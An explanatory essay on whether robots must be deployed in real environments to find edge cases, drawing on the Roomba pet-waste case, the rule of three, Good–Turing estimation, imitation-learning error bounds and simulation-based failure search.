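# Do robots have to operate in real environments to find the edge cases that training data misses?

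## What an edge case is and how one can be found

Many robots now learn their behavior from recorded examples instead of following hand-written rules. Such a robot can do a job well for weeks and then fail in a situation that its examples did not contain. An edge case, or corner case, is a rare situation in which a usually reliable robot fails or behaves unsafely. Roboticists disagree about whether developers can find edge cases in advance, or whether some appear only when robots work in real homes, factories and streets.

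A well-known example involves the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from the American company iRobot. One night in 2016, the dog of a customer named Jesse Newton defecated in the living room shortly before the family's Roomba was due to start at 1:30 a.m. The robot drove through the mess and left a 25-foot trail through the house, NBC New York reported. It could not detect this kind of obstacle, according to KitGuru's *Roomba creators are working on poo detection issues*. This was a freak event for Newton, but iRobot was familiar with the complaint. Another owner, whose account Gizmodo relayed, had the same problem between five and ten times in two years.

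iRobot tried sensors for pressure and odor, without success. It then turned to image recognition, which required pictures. Apartment Therapy's *Good News* describes how the company built up a library of photographs of real pet waste, some of which employees took at home, and of imitations in Play-Doh. A later model, the j7+, uses a camera to recognize solid waste and steer around it, as Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop* reported.

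Most of the current debate concerns robots that do far more than vacuum. They run on a policy, the learned program that turns what a robot senses into what it does. The largest policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, set out how developers usually train one. They start from a dataset *D* of demonstrations, that is, recordings of a robot doing tasks correctly. The training procedure then adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, to maximize

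$$\mathbb{E}_{(a,o,\ell)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o,\ell)\right]$$

Here *o* is what the robot senses, ℓ is the instruction, *a* is the recorded movement, and π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *o*, ℓ) is the probability that the policy assigns to that movement. The policy learns to make the recorded movements likely in the recorded situations. Because the average runs only over *D*, the formula doesn't directly constrain what the robot does in situations that *D* lacks, where the policy has to extrapolate.

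A robot model can sometimes handle situations that its training data lacks. π0.5, a model trained by Black and colleagues, cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were absent from its data, in runs of 10 to 15 minutes. Only about 400 hours of its data came from mobile robots in real homes, and 97.6 percent of the examples in the first training phase came from other sources, such as other kinds of robot and the web. Yet small changes to a task can make the same model fail. *LangGap* (2026) tested π0.5 on altered versions of benchmark tasks over many rollouts (a rollout is one run of a policy on a task, from start to success or failure). When the object had to go somewhere else, such as on a stove instead of a plate, the model failed in all 260 rollouts. When the robot had to handle a different object, it succeeded in 223 of 760.

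Coverage is the share of situations a robot will meet that are represented in its training or test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets in use. *Opening Articulated Structures in the Real World* (2024) illustrates both with a robot built to open cabinets and similar furniture. Its vision system was trained on images of luxury homes, but the robot was tested mostly in offices and apartments on a university campus. During testing, the vision system overlooked some cabinets and mistook keyholes for handles.

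Nobody can record every situation a robot might face. The essay *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* gives a rough count of the possible configurations for a mobile robot with two arms. Eighteen numbers describe the robot's own position and posture, and every nearby object adds six more. If each number can take just ten values, a scene with one object has 10<sup>24</sup> configurations and a scene with five has 10<sup>48</sup>. The essay notes that only a small part of this space matters in practice, so the count is not an estimate of how much data a robot needs. The situations that recordings miss or barely cover are mostly in the long tail, which consists of the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter.

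Whether a situation counts as rare also depends on the dataset. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, point out that one earlier classification treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, while the automated driving systems of BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. They therefore define a corner case by the training data alone. If *x* is what the sensors record and *y* is its correct label, the pair is a corner case when its probability under the training data is close to zero:

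$$P_D(x,y)\approx 0$$

The definition covers both a strange object in an otherwise familiar picture, such as an unknown animal on the road, and a change to the whole picture, such as fog. Under this definition, fog stops being a corner case once developers add foggy images to the training set.

This definition is precise, but it leaves out failure. A robot may cope well in a home it has never seen, and it may fail in a situation that its data contains. Schmidt and colleagues mention one such situation, a child who may step out from between parked cars. This is a known risk that calls for slower driving more than for better recognition. A definition used to assess safety therefore has to include failure. Developers can also keep a robot out of some difficult situations by limiting its operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and tasks for which it is approved.

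### Three kinds of gap

A robot can be unprepared for a situation because nobody thought of it. Examples are hard to give in advance, since anyone who names one has thought of it. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, gives a stuck bolt, a rotten piece of produce and a child darting into the kitchen as surprises that a robot must handle, but a developer could write a test for each of them. People mostly discover the situations nobody thought of in hindsight. The researchers with the cabinet-opening robot wrote that their large-scale evaluation had "revealed unforeseen failure modes". Even there, some problems were easier to foresee than others. Anybody could have predicted that offices look different from luxury homes, though perhaps not that keyholes would matter.

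In other cases developers know about a situation, but the data contains too few examples of it or none. Pet waste was such a case for years, between the first complaints and the library of photographs. *Beyond the Majority* (2026) compared a policy trained on a balanced set of demonstrations with one trained on a version of the set in which some tasks had few examples. On those rare tasks, the second policy was four times as likely to fail while the robot's hand was still approaching the object. *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies* (2026) found a similar effect within a single task. The task and the target object stayed fixed and only the surrounding clutter varied, and success was generally lower in the kinds of scene with few training examples. A training method designed for such imbalance raised average success on a real robot from 28.5 to 34.3 percent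 without adding new situations to the data, but about two in three attempts still failed.

A robot can also create an unfamiliar situation itself. Suppose its gripper brushes a cup on the way to a plate and the cup tips over. The kitchen, cup and task are all familiar, but people who demonstrate a task rarely knock cups over. The recordings therefore contain few examples of what to do next, which makes a second error more likely than the first. These situations are hard to cover with a list because they depend on the mistakes of a particular policy. A new version of the policy will make different mistakes and end up in different situations.

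### Ways to look for a failure

Developers have six main ways to look for failures, and the costs and risks differ a good deal.

- Curated datasets: developers search existing recordings for difficult cases or alter recordings to create them, as Schmidt and colleagues did when they added fog to a set of road images. This is cheap and endangers nobody, but it cannot go beyond what somebody once recorded or thought of adding.
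- People with sensors: people record their own work with phones, wearable cameras or hand-held grippers (robot grippers that a person carries and operates by hand). No robot can break anything, though the payments add up at scale and the recordings expose people's homes.
- Simulation: a policy acts in a virtual environment, which engineers either program from the laws of physics or generate with a world model, a learned generator that predicts what a robot's sensors would show after an action. Each attempt costs only computing time and hurts no one, but a failure may be an artifact of the simulator, and a real failure may never appear in it.
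- Supervised tests: staff bring the robot to a real place and watch it, ready to intervene. Every attempt costs working hours, and the risk stays small as long as the supervisor reacts in time.
- Deployment: the robot does real work outside the developer's own test sites. Customers help to pay for the hours, but they and the people around them bear the risk of whatever goes wrong.
- Exploration: the robot itself chooses places, objects or actions in order to gather new experience. It does little useful work meanwhile, it wears out and breaks things, and it deliberately enters situations where nobody knows how it will behave.

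Some of these methods already run at large scale. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, collects videos of people at work. Its *Introducing Index* reports 116 different environments and 1,146 different handled objects per 1,000 hours, and $15 million in payments to the people who film. The company's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a control layer that it trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 environments at once.

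Figure has also published the results of a supervised test. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the company had its robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where it had collected no data. It set the grading rules beforehand, gave no credit for partial success, and counted any human intervention for safety as a failure. The policy completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 percent, according to Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. An otherwise identical policy that had not first learned from the Index videos managed about 9 percent. These are the company's own figures. They are good evidence that recordings of people help robots in unfamiliar homes, but with an average of 14 attempts per home, the test could find common failures and would have missed most rare ones.

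Deployment differs from exploration, although in both a robot operates in the real world and gathers data. A humanoid robot from Figure spent ten months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where it placed sheet-metal parts for welding. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours, which comes to about one part every 50 seconds. The plant had also put up additional safety barriers and partitions. Repetitive work and barriers make sense for production, but they keep the robot away from new situations. By the 90,000th part, the developers were learning something about the robot's reliability but very little about what it would do with an unfamiliar object such as a towel.

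In such a job, people usually introduce anything new and then have to deal with it. Understanding AI (2026) describes a robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that takes boxes from a shelf and drops them into a chute. Its maker, Galbot, had to retrain it for every new item in stock.

A home is more varied, so a household robot will meet new things without looking for them. But it explores only if it seeks them out, for example by opening an unfamiliar cupboard without being asked. A robot that explores may also misread what it finds. In *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026), AI models had to explore household devices, such as a flashlight, by viewing them from different sides and pressing or pulling their parts. Misread visual details caused about 66 percent of the best model's errors.

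### What "needed" can mean

Some developers think robots must operate in real environments. Bernt Børnich, chief executive of 1X, which is taking orders for a household humanoid called NEO, has acknowledged that full autonomy may come only with large amounts of data from early customers, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* explains that this is because every home holds different things in different places, and they keep changing. Others expect simulation and good data to be enough. Figure leans this way when it calls generalization "a data problem", although it insists that the data must come from the real world, where people, not robots, collect it. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* accepts that robots need wide real experience but doubts that most deployed robots encounter enough new situations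 to provide it. 1X and Figure both have a financial interest in the approach they recommend.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because robots could need to operate in real environments to discover a failure, to measure how often it occurs, or to fix it.

The Roomba's failure was discovered in customers' homes, but anyone who has lived with a puppy could have predicted it. No one can work out by reasoning alone, though, how often a dog has an accident in the path of a vacuum cleaner at 1:30 in the morning. A simulator can produce the scene a million times, but somebody has to supply the frequency with which it occurs in real homes. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, meaning the hours, miles or attempts over which a robot could have met the failure. A deployed robot that repeats one job is poor at discovering new failures but good for measuring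 failure rates, because it builds up exposure to that job.

The fix came largely from photographs and modeling clay, but it also required a diagnosis, which a bare record of failure does not contain. According to *Teach and Grow* (2026), rare failures become much more useful once the robot has recorded their cause, for example that a grasp failed because a transparent wall confused its depth sensing. Developers who know the cause may be able to produce the missing examples in a workshop, whereas another thousand hours of operation without a diagnosis may only repeat the failure.

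Børnich's argument is mostly about fixing, since his robots are to learn from the homes they work in. The doubts about deployment data concern both discovery and fixing. Neither side says much about measurement, although a buyer or regulator would probably ask about that first. Evidence that settles the question for one purpose can leave it open for the other two, so theory, simulation studies, data-collection experiments and the record of working fleets each have to be assessed for all three.

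## What statistics and learning theory say about unseen failures

Suppose a household robot has loaded a dishwasher 1,000 times without breaking a plate. The record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about rare accidents. A robot that breaks a plate once in every 2,000 loads, on average, still has a 61 percent chance of breaking none in 1,000. Statistics can set an upper limit on the failure rate consistent with a clean record, and can help estimate how much of the risk comes from failures nobody has seen yet. Learning theory explains why a robot that imitates people gets into situations they never showed it.

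### What a clean record proves

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt fails. If the attempts are independent, so that one outcome has no bearing on the next, the chance of *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

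The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For the dishwasher it gives 3/1,000, so the robot might still break something as often as once in every 333 loads. The humanoid at BMW's plant moved more than 90,000 parts. If it had dropped none of them, the bound would be about one drop in 30,000 parts.

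In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, developers would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. When the report came out, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its death rate was about 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate.

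The 275 million miles are enough only if no one dies during them. If one person does, the same claim requires about 435 million. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, rather than only show that it is below some limit, developers have to observe about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, this takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Safer cars would take even longer because they would have fewer deaths per mile.

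Milder failures are much easier to measure. Kalra and Paddock put reported injuries at 77 and reported crashes at 190 per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury or crash would be enough for either measurement. Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many miles the cars drove. American companies must report their self-driving cars' crashes but not their mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded safety institute IIHS. Waymo does publish its mileage, and counts 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles, which is still above the human rate.

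RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that nobody may be able to gauge the safety of these cars accurately until a great many of them are on the road. Household robots pose the same problem. To be confident that a robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours, a regulator would need three million hours without a serious injury. Supervised tests on this scale would occupy 1,500 full-time employees for a year. If 10,000 customers each used their robot for two hours a day, they would supply the hours in five months, but they would also be the people at risk. Developers who release robots in stages are trying to limit this risk while the hours add up.

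### How many kinds of failure remain

The rule of three bounds the rate of a failure that somebody has already defined. It gives no indication of how many other kinds exist. Ecologists know this problem well. In the early 1940s Alexander Steven Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, wanted to know how many new species another two years would bring. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked on a related question at Bletchley Park, where they were breaking the German Enigma cipher, and they arrived at a remarkably simple estimate. If a log contains *N* observations, and *N*<sub>1</sub> of them belong to types that occur only once in the log, then

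$$P(\text{next observation is a new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

To see why, suppose a log records 200 robot failures over 10,000 hours, and 60 of them are the only failure of their type. Each of those 60 would have been a surprise to someone who had seen only the other 199 entries. Since 30 percent of the logged failures would have been surprises, 30 percent is a sensible guess for the chance that the next failure will be of a new type. Developers should then expect a new type about once every 170 hours, which is 10,000 hours divided by 60.

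Good–Turing estimation is useful because developers can apply it without knowing how many types of failure exist. But the result depends on how they define a type. An engineer who files "dropped a blue mug" and "dropped a green mug" separately will get a higher estimate than one who files both under "dropped a mug". The method also gives a scratched table the same weight as an injured child. And the estimate applies only to the conditions that produced the log, so 200 failures in warehouses are a poor guide to failures in kitchens.

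In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) used two imaginary worlds to show why the number of types of unsafe surprise matters. In both worlds, a car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles. The first has 100 types, each appearing once per 100 million miles, and the second has 100,000 types, each appearing once per 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing reveals practically every type in the first world, about ten times each, but only 1 percent of the types in the second. Fixing those would increase the distance between surprises in the second world from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

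The same example works for robots if one counts hours. Suppose there are *K* types of surprise, each with a rate of λ per hour. The chance that a particular type hasn't appeared after *T* hours is *e*<sup>−λ*T*</sup>. If developers then fix every type they have seen, and all the fixes work perfectly, the remaining rate is

$$R(T) = K\lambda\, e^{-\lambda T}$$

Here are two worlds in which a robot initially meets one surprise per 1,000 hours, and in which the developers make their fixes after 100,000 hours:

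| | World with 10 types | World with 10,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of each type | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 10 million hours |
| Surprises in 100,000 hours | about 100 | about 100 |
| Average sightings per type | 10 | 0.01 |
| Chance that a type stays unseen | 0.005 percent | 99 percent |
| Time between surprises after the fixes | 22 million hours | 1,010 hours |

Before any fixes, the two worlds have the same failure rate, but the Good–Turing estimate can tell them apart because it uses the number of types seen exactly once. In the world with 10 types, almost none appears exactly once, while in the other, about 99 of the 100 surprises are of types that do. Developers who fix each type as soon as they see it lose this signal, because no type can then appear twice. They have to track how often surprises occur over time instead. In the world with 10 types, surprises would nearly stop after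 50,000 hours, while in the other they would continue at almost the same rate.

A large enough fleet can eventually exhaust the surprises even in the second world. Halving the rate of surprises there takes 6.9 million hours, which 1,000 robots working around the clock would accumulate in under ten months, encountering about 5,000 surprises on the way. In Koopman's version, halving the rate takes 69 billion miles, which is about 400 times the distance Waymo had driven by the end of 2025 but only about eight days of driving for the whole United States. Whether exposure can exhaust the tail therefore depends on the size of the fleet and on how many accidents people will tolerate in the meantime.

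Nobody knows which of the two worlds is closer to the real one. Koopman called the real distribution heavy-tailed on his slide, meaning that a large share of the total risk comes from very rare events, but he added a question mark. The main reason to expect a heavy tail is that ordinary things can combine in unusual ways. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign up, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign around. Any decent training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but not necessarily in this arrangement.

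The online essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* estimates the number of such combinations in a machine with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a new problem. Its answer is 100<sup>6</sup>, or a trillion, which is too high because it counts the same six subsystems once for every possible order. There are about 1.2 billion distinct groups of six, and most of them presumably cause no trouble. The essay concludes that fixing problems one by one will never bring the failure rate close to zero, and a billion combinations would be enough to support that if each needed its own fix.

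A learned policy probably doesn't need a separate fix for every combination, because training on one case usually changes its behavior in similar ones. Suppose the 10,000 types fall into 10 families of 1,000, and fixing one member fixes the whole family. Each family then turns up once in 10,000 hours, which makes the second world equivalent to the first. π0.5's success in unfamiliar kitchens suggests that large policies generalize this way to some extent, but its failures on slightly altered tasks suggest that the families can be small. Koopman adds that retraining may not even fix the case that prompted it.

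He also doubts that developers can solve the problem of a heavy tail by fixing failures as they find them. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of his argument, recommends that developers use the failures they have seen to imagine whole classes of others, and build vehicles that can detect unfamiliar situations and stay safe in them.

### Situations that a robot's own mistakes create

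The discussion so far has assumed that surprises come from outside the robot at a steady rate. But a robot's own mistakes, such as tipping over a cup, also create surprises. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how quickly such mistakes can add up.

Suppose a policy picks the wrong action with probability ε at each step, as long as it remains in the kind of situation that the demonstrations contain. The task has *T* steps. A first mistake can happen at any of them, and afterwards the policy may be in unfamiliar territory and keep making mistakes until the task ends. There are *T* chances for trouble to begin, and each can cost up to *T* further steps, so

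$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here *J* is the expected total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1, π̂ is the learned policy and π\* is the demonstrator. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the learned policy adds at most one mistake on average over a task of 100 steps, and up to 100 over a task of 1,000 steps. Some problems reach this worst case.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Developers first train a policy on demonstrations and let it run. An expert then labels every situation the policy got into with the action that the expert would have taken there. The developers add these labels to the data, retrain the policy, and repeat the process. Under some technical assumptions the bound becomes

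$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

The error rate ε<sub>*N*</sub> now refers to the situations the learner itself visited over *N* rounds, and *O*(1) doesn't grow with the length of the task. The factor *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can easily fix a mistake, such as by standing a tipped cup upright, *u* is small and the total loss grows only in proportion to *T*. When a mistake is irreversible, such as breaking a glass, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears.

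In a racing game whose track floats in space, a policy trained only on a human player's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all alike and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., a policy trained only on an expert's demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed what to do when standing against one.

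Both experiments took place entirely in video games. The argument requires the policy to act and observe the consequences, but those consequences need not be physical, so an accurate simulator would work just as well. The Mario simulator had the further advantage that the expert was a planning program with access to the exact state of the game. The argument therefore supports letting robots make their own mistakes, but not specifically in real environments such as customers' kitchens.

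Later work has found that imitation can do better than the quadratic bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyzes the log-probability training objective from the previous section. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, the study shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$D_H^2\left(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^*}\right) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

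The left side measures how much whole runs of the learned policy differ from the demonstrator's, *n* is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies the training procedure can choose from. Task length doesn't appear on the right side, so longer tasks don't necessarily require more demonstrations.

This result works best when actions are discrete, like the buttons of a game controller, because a policy can press exactly the right button. A continuous action, such as the angle of a robot's elbow, will always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this can cause large errors even in stable systems, where the effects of a small push die away exponentially fast. In some problems of this kind, a smooth, deterministic imitator of a smooth, deterministic expert makes larger errors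 in operation than on the demonstrations, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

In their proof, the learner faces one of two possible systems, each with its own expert. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system is real, and the corrections that keep one stable destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but the learner wouldn't be imitating either expert. In a simulation of such a system, a controller that did nothing was further off at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

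The difficulty depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to its actions. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner with this knowledge can avoid the exponential growth, although the methods may take too much computation to be practical. This again favors simulation, since a good simulator provides that knowledge.

Some methods avoid the problem without any practice by the learner. One is action chunking, in which the policy carries out a short sequence of movements, such as four or eight, before it uses its sensors again. Another is the diffusion policy, which generates movements from random noise and can represent several ways of doing a task. Both are already common in robotics. If a system is unstable to begin with, such as a broom balanced on a hand, the demonstrations must also show the expert correcting a wide range of small deviations, because a better policy design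 isn't enough.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends adding noise to the expert's movements during the demonstration, so that the expert has to recover repeatedly. The study found that DAgger can do worse than this method when the learner's early attempts are poor. However, the added noise produces only small local errors, so the demonstrations won't show a robot what to do after a larger failure, such as flooding a kitchen.

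### What a simulator cannot contain

A simulator can supply the robot's own mistakes, but only those that it can represent. Let Θ be the set of all scenarios that the simulator's settings can produce, such as every allowed combination of objects, positions and lighting. For a policy π and a scenario θ, the simulator computes a run, sim(π, θ), and a checking program decides whether the run counts as a failure. Any search, however clever and however long, can return only members of

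$$F_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = \{\theta \in \Theta : \text{Fail}(\text{sim}(\pi,\theta)) = 1\}$$

A real failure can be missing from this set even though the robot would certainly fail. The simulator may have no setting for the situation, as when the simulated kitchen has no liquids and the real one has milk on the floor. It may include the scene but model the physics too crudely, so that a sponge keeps its shape when the gripper squeezes it. Or the checking program may lack the relevant rule. For example, a robot that puts a child's drawing in the recycling would pass under most definitions of successful tidying that an engineer would write.

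Koopman's slides make the same objection to simulation and to closed test courses: "Only tests things you have thought of!" More computing time doesn't remove this limit, because it explores Θ more thoroughly without enlarging it. World models loosen the limit somewhat, since they learn from recordings what a scene can contain and nobody has to program each object. But they aren't guaranteed to generate something their recordings lack, or to get its behavior right.

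Simulation can be extremely useful despite this limit on discovery, because people have to think of the ingredients of a scenario but not of every combination. Ten settings with ten values each give ten billion scenes. If much of the long tail consists of ordinary things in unusual arrangements, as Koopman argues, a simulator with people, poles and stop signs can produce a good part of it.

Artificial tests also find defects that real operation misses. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, report that feeding combinations of valid and invalid values into a robot's software commonly exposed defects that extensive field testing had missed. In one case from Koopman's talk, a command to move a joint to an angle of "infinity" made a robot arm spin dangerously. A robot might work for years before a fault produced that command by chance, possibly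 while someone was standing next to it.

Suppose that, in the world with 10,000 types of surprise, a simulator can represent 9,000 of them, and developers find and fix them all. The robot would then go 10,000 hours between surprises, up from 1,000. If the developers instead ran the robot for 100,000 hours in the real world and fixed the surprises they found, it would go only 1,010 hours between surprises. They could never find the remaining 1,000 types in the simulator. They could in principle find them in real operation, but each type appears only once in 10 million hours. This comparison favors simulation because it assumes that every fix also works on the physical robot.

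When a search deliberately oversamples rare scenes, a technique called importance sampling can correct the resulting estimate of the failure rate, but only if someone supplies how often those scenes occur in the real world.

### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three and the two-world example both assume that events are independent, that the world doesn't change, and that the software changes only through perfect fixes. None of these assumptions holds for real robots, mostly in ways that make the results look better than they are.

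Attempts are not independent when they share a cause of failure. Figure's test made 420 attempts in 30 homes. Suppose that none of the homes had a glass coffee table, which might confuse the robot's cameras. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.7 percent on the share of attempts with such a table. But a home has a glass table during all of its attempts or none, so the real sample is 30 homes and the bound is 10 percent. Robots with the same software can also fail together. Koopman warns that a power outage could put many robotaxis in a difficult situation at once, just when their remote assistants are busiest.

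The world also changes, as when manufacturers release new appliances or families get puppies. Suppose that in the world with 10 types, one new type of surprise appears for every 10,000 hours of operation. Even if developers keep fixing failures, the robot will still meet about one surprise per 10,000 hours in the long run, because that is how often new types appear. Earlier testing, whether real or simulated, cannot bring the long-run rate below this.

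Software is the most awkward case because developers change it on purpose. *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) argues that companies generally shouldn't count miles driven before the last change that could affect safety as evidence that the current version is safe. A fix can introduce a new fault, and developers would have to restart the mile count from zero to rule this out by driving alone. Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars cover 420,000 miles in a week. If the company updates the software weekly and counts only the miles since the last update, even a week without a crash leaves an upper bound of about 714 crashes per 100 million miles, nearly four times the rate of reported crashes for human drivers.

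Starting from zero is too strict for an update that changes only the color of a menu, and Koopman, Kane and Black accept that engineering analysis can justify keeping some of the older evidence. This is harder for a retrained policy, because a small addition to the training data may change its behavior in situations that nobody thought to check. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) names software updates and environmental changes among the reasons to distrust calculations like RAND's. In the same discussion, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who has studied the limits of software testing since the 1990s. Strigini agrees that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, but he defends its conclusion that anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving will have to wait a long time.

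Software updates are easier to test in simulation than with a fleet. Developers can run a new version through every old scenario overnight, but they cannot repeat the fleet's past miles with the new software.

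## Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator with ten settings of ten values each can produce ten billion scenes. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) tested simulated robot arms on a single high-end graphics card at about 2,200 short runs an hour. At that rate, ten billion runs would take around 500 years. Developers therefore have to choose which scenes to run, and choosing well can reveal failures years sooner than random testing would.

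### How a search works

A household robot might have to carry a glass of water across a kitchen. In a simulated test of this task, its developers first choose which parameters can vary, such as how slippery the floor is, how full the glass is and where the chairs stand, and set a range for each.

The developers then define failure. They need to count spilling water as a failure and also set a time limit, because a robot that never leaves the sink spills nothing. Recording a measurement, as well as whether each run failed, helps them decide where to look next. If the water came within 2 millimeters of the rim in one run and within 20 millimeters in another, neither run is a failure, but the developers know to search for failures in conditions similar to the first run.

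The first batch of runs covers the parameter ranges evenly. Suppose that 1,000 runs produce 12 spills, 11 of them with a nearly full glass on a slippery floor. The developers use most of the second batch to test similar scenes. They spread the remaining runs across the rest of the kitchen to look for other kinds of failure, since the twelfth spill may have a different cause. They repeat the process until new batches stop producing new kinds of failure or the computing budget runs out. Software can choose the scenes automatically, which becomes necessary when there are too many parameters for a person to track.

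### Finding where a robot arm starts to fail

Kim, of the South Korean company AgentAI, applied this approach to the common factory job of picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere. The simulation varied eight parameters: the object's friction, mass, size, shape and balance, its placement, the number of obstacles, and the error in the arm's joint positions. A run succeeded if the object came to rest within 3 centimeters of its target in 15 seconds. The arms followed a hand-written program, not a learned policy.

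In the first stage, Kim made 10,000 runs with a Franka Panda arm, which had a two-fingered gripper, and 10,000 with a UR5e arm, which had a suction gripper. Only five parameters varied in the UR5e runs. Kim spread the runs evenly with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each continuous parameter into as many slices as there are runs and uses each slice exactly once. The Franka succeeded in 33.3 percent of its runs and the UR5e in 74.3 percent.

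The second stage concentrated on conditions in which the robot sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, on the reasoning that developers learn little from a run whose outcome they could have predicted. Kim divided the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins, kept the bins in which the success rate was between 30 and 70 percent, and drew another 10,000 Franka runs from the ranges they covered. Of these, 30 percent used slippery objects weighing at least half a kilogram. All 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours.

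The Franka failed less often in the second stage than in the first, in 36 percent of runs instead of 67 percent. A search meant to collect as many failures as possible would have done badly by this standard, but Kim wanted to locate the boundary. The fitted result is a formula for the friction at which half of the attempts succeed:

$$\mu^*(m)=\frac{1.469+0.419\,m}{3.691-1.400\,m}$$

Here *m* is the object's mass in kilograms. An object of 0.1 kilograms needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.43, and one of 1 kilogram needs at least 0.82. (Kim's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which does not follow from the formula.) A factory could respond to such a result by limiting what the arm may lift or by putting rubber on the gripper.

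More friction doesn't prevent every failure, though. With slippery objects, the gripper often lost its hold repeatedly until time ran out. Once the friction coefficient exceeded about 0.77, collisions with obstacles became the most common failure. Developers who looked only at the overall success rate would have missed this change.

The benefit of the second stage is harder to judge. Kim fitted a statistical model that predicts a run's chance of failure from its parameters. Given one failed and one successful run, a model based on the first stage rated the failed run as riskier 75.4 percent of the time. Adding the second stage raised this to 78.0 percent. But Kim reports the same 75.4 percent for both 10,000 and 20,000 evenly spread runs, so it is unclear how carefully the study separated the effect of choosing runs better from the effect of adding more.

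An arm that fails two times out of three also doesn't need focused sampling, because almost any batch of scenes will contain failures. Focused sampling should matter more for a robot that fails once in 100,000 attempts, but ROBOGATE does not test this.

Kim also ran seven vision-language-action models through 68 scenarios, and none succeeded in any of them. A scripted controller completed all 68. One of the models, a version of Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, had succeeded 97.65 percent of the time on tasks in another simulator. Kim attributes the drop to differences in rendering, physics and objects. The models failed even with ordinary objects in good light, so the failures probably reflect one general mismatch between the models and the new simulator rather than 68 separate edge cases. A search can reveal little about such a policy, because there is no boundary between success and failure to find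 until the policy sometimes succeeds. Kim has not yet checked any of the results on a physical arm.

### Correcting for a search that looks for trouble

A search that concentrates on dangerous scenes overestimates how often a robot fails. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each run by the scene's probability in real use divided by its probability in the search.

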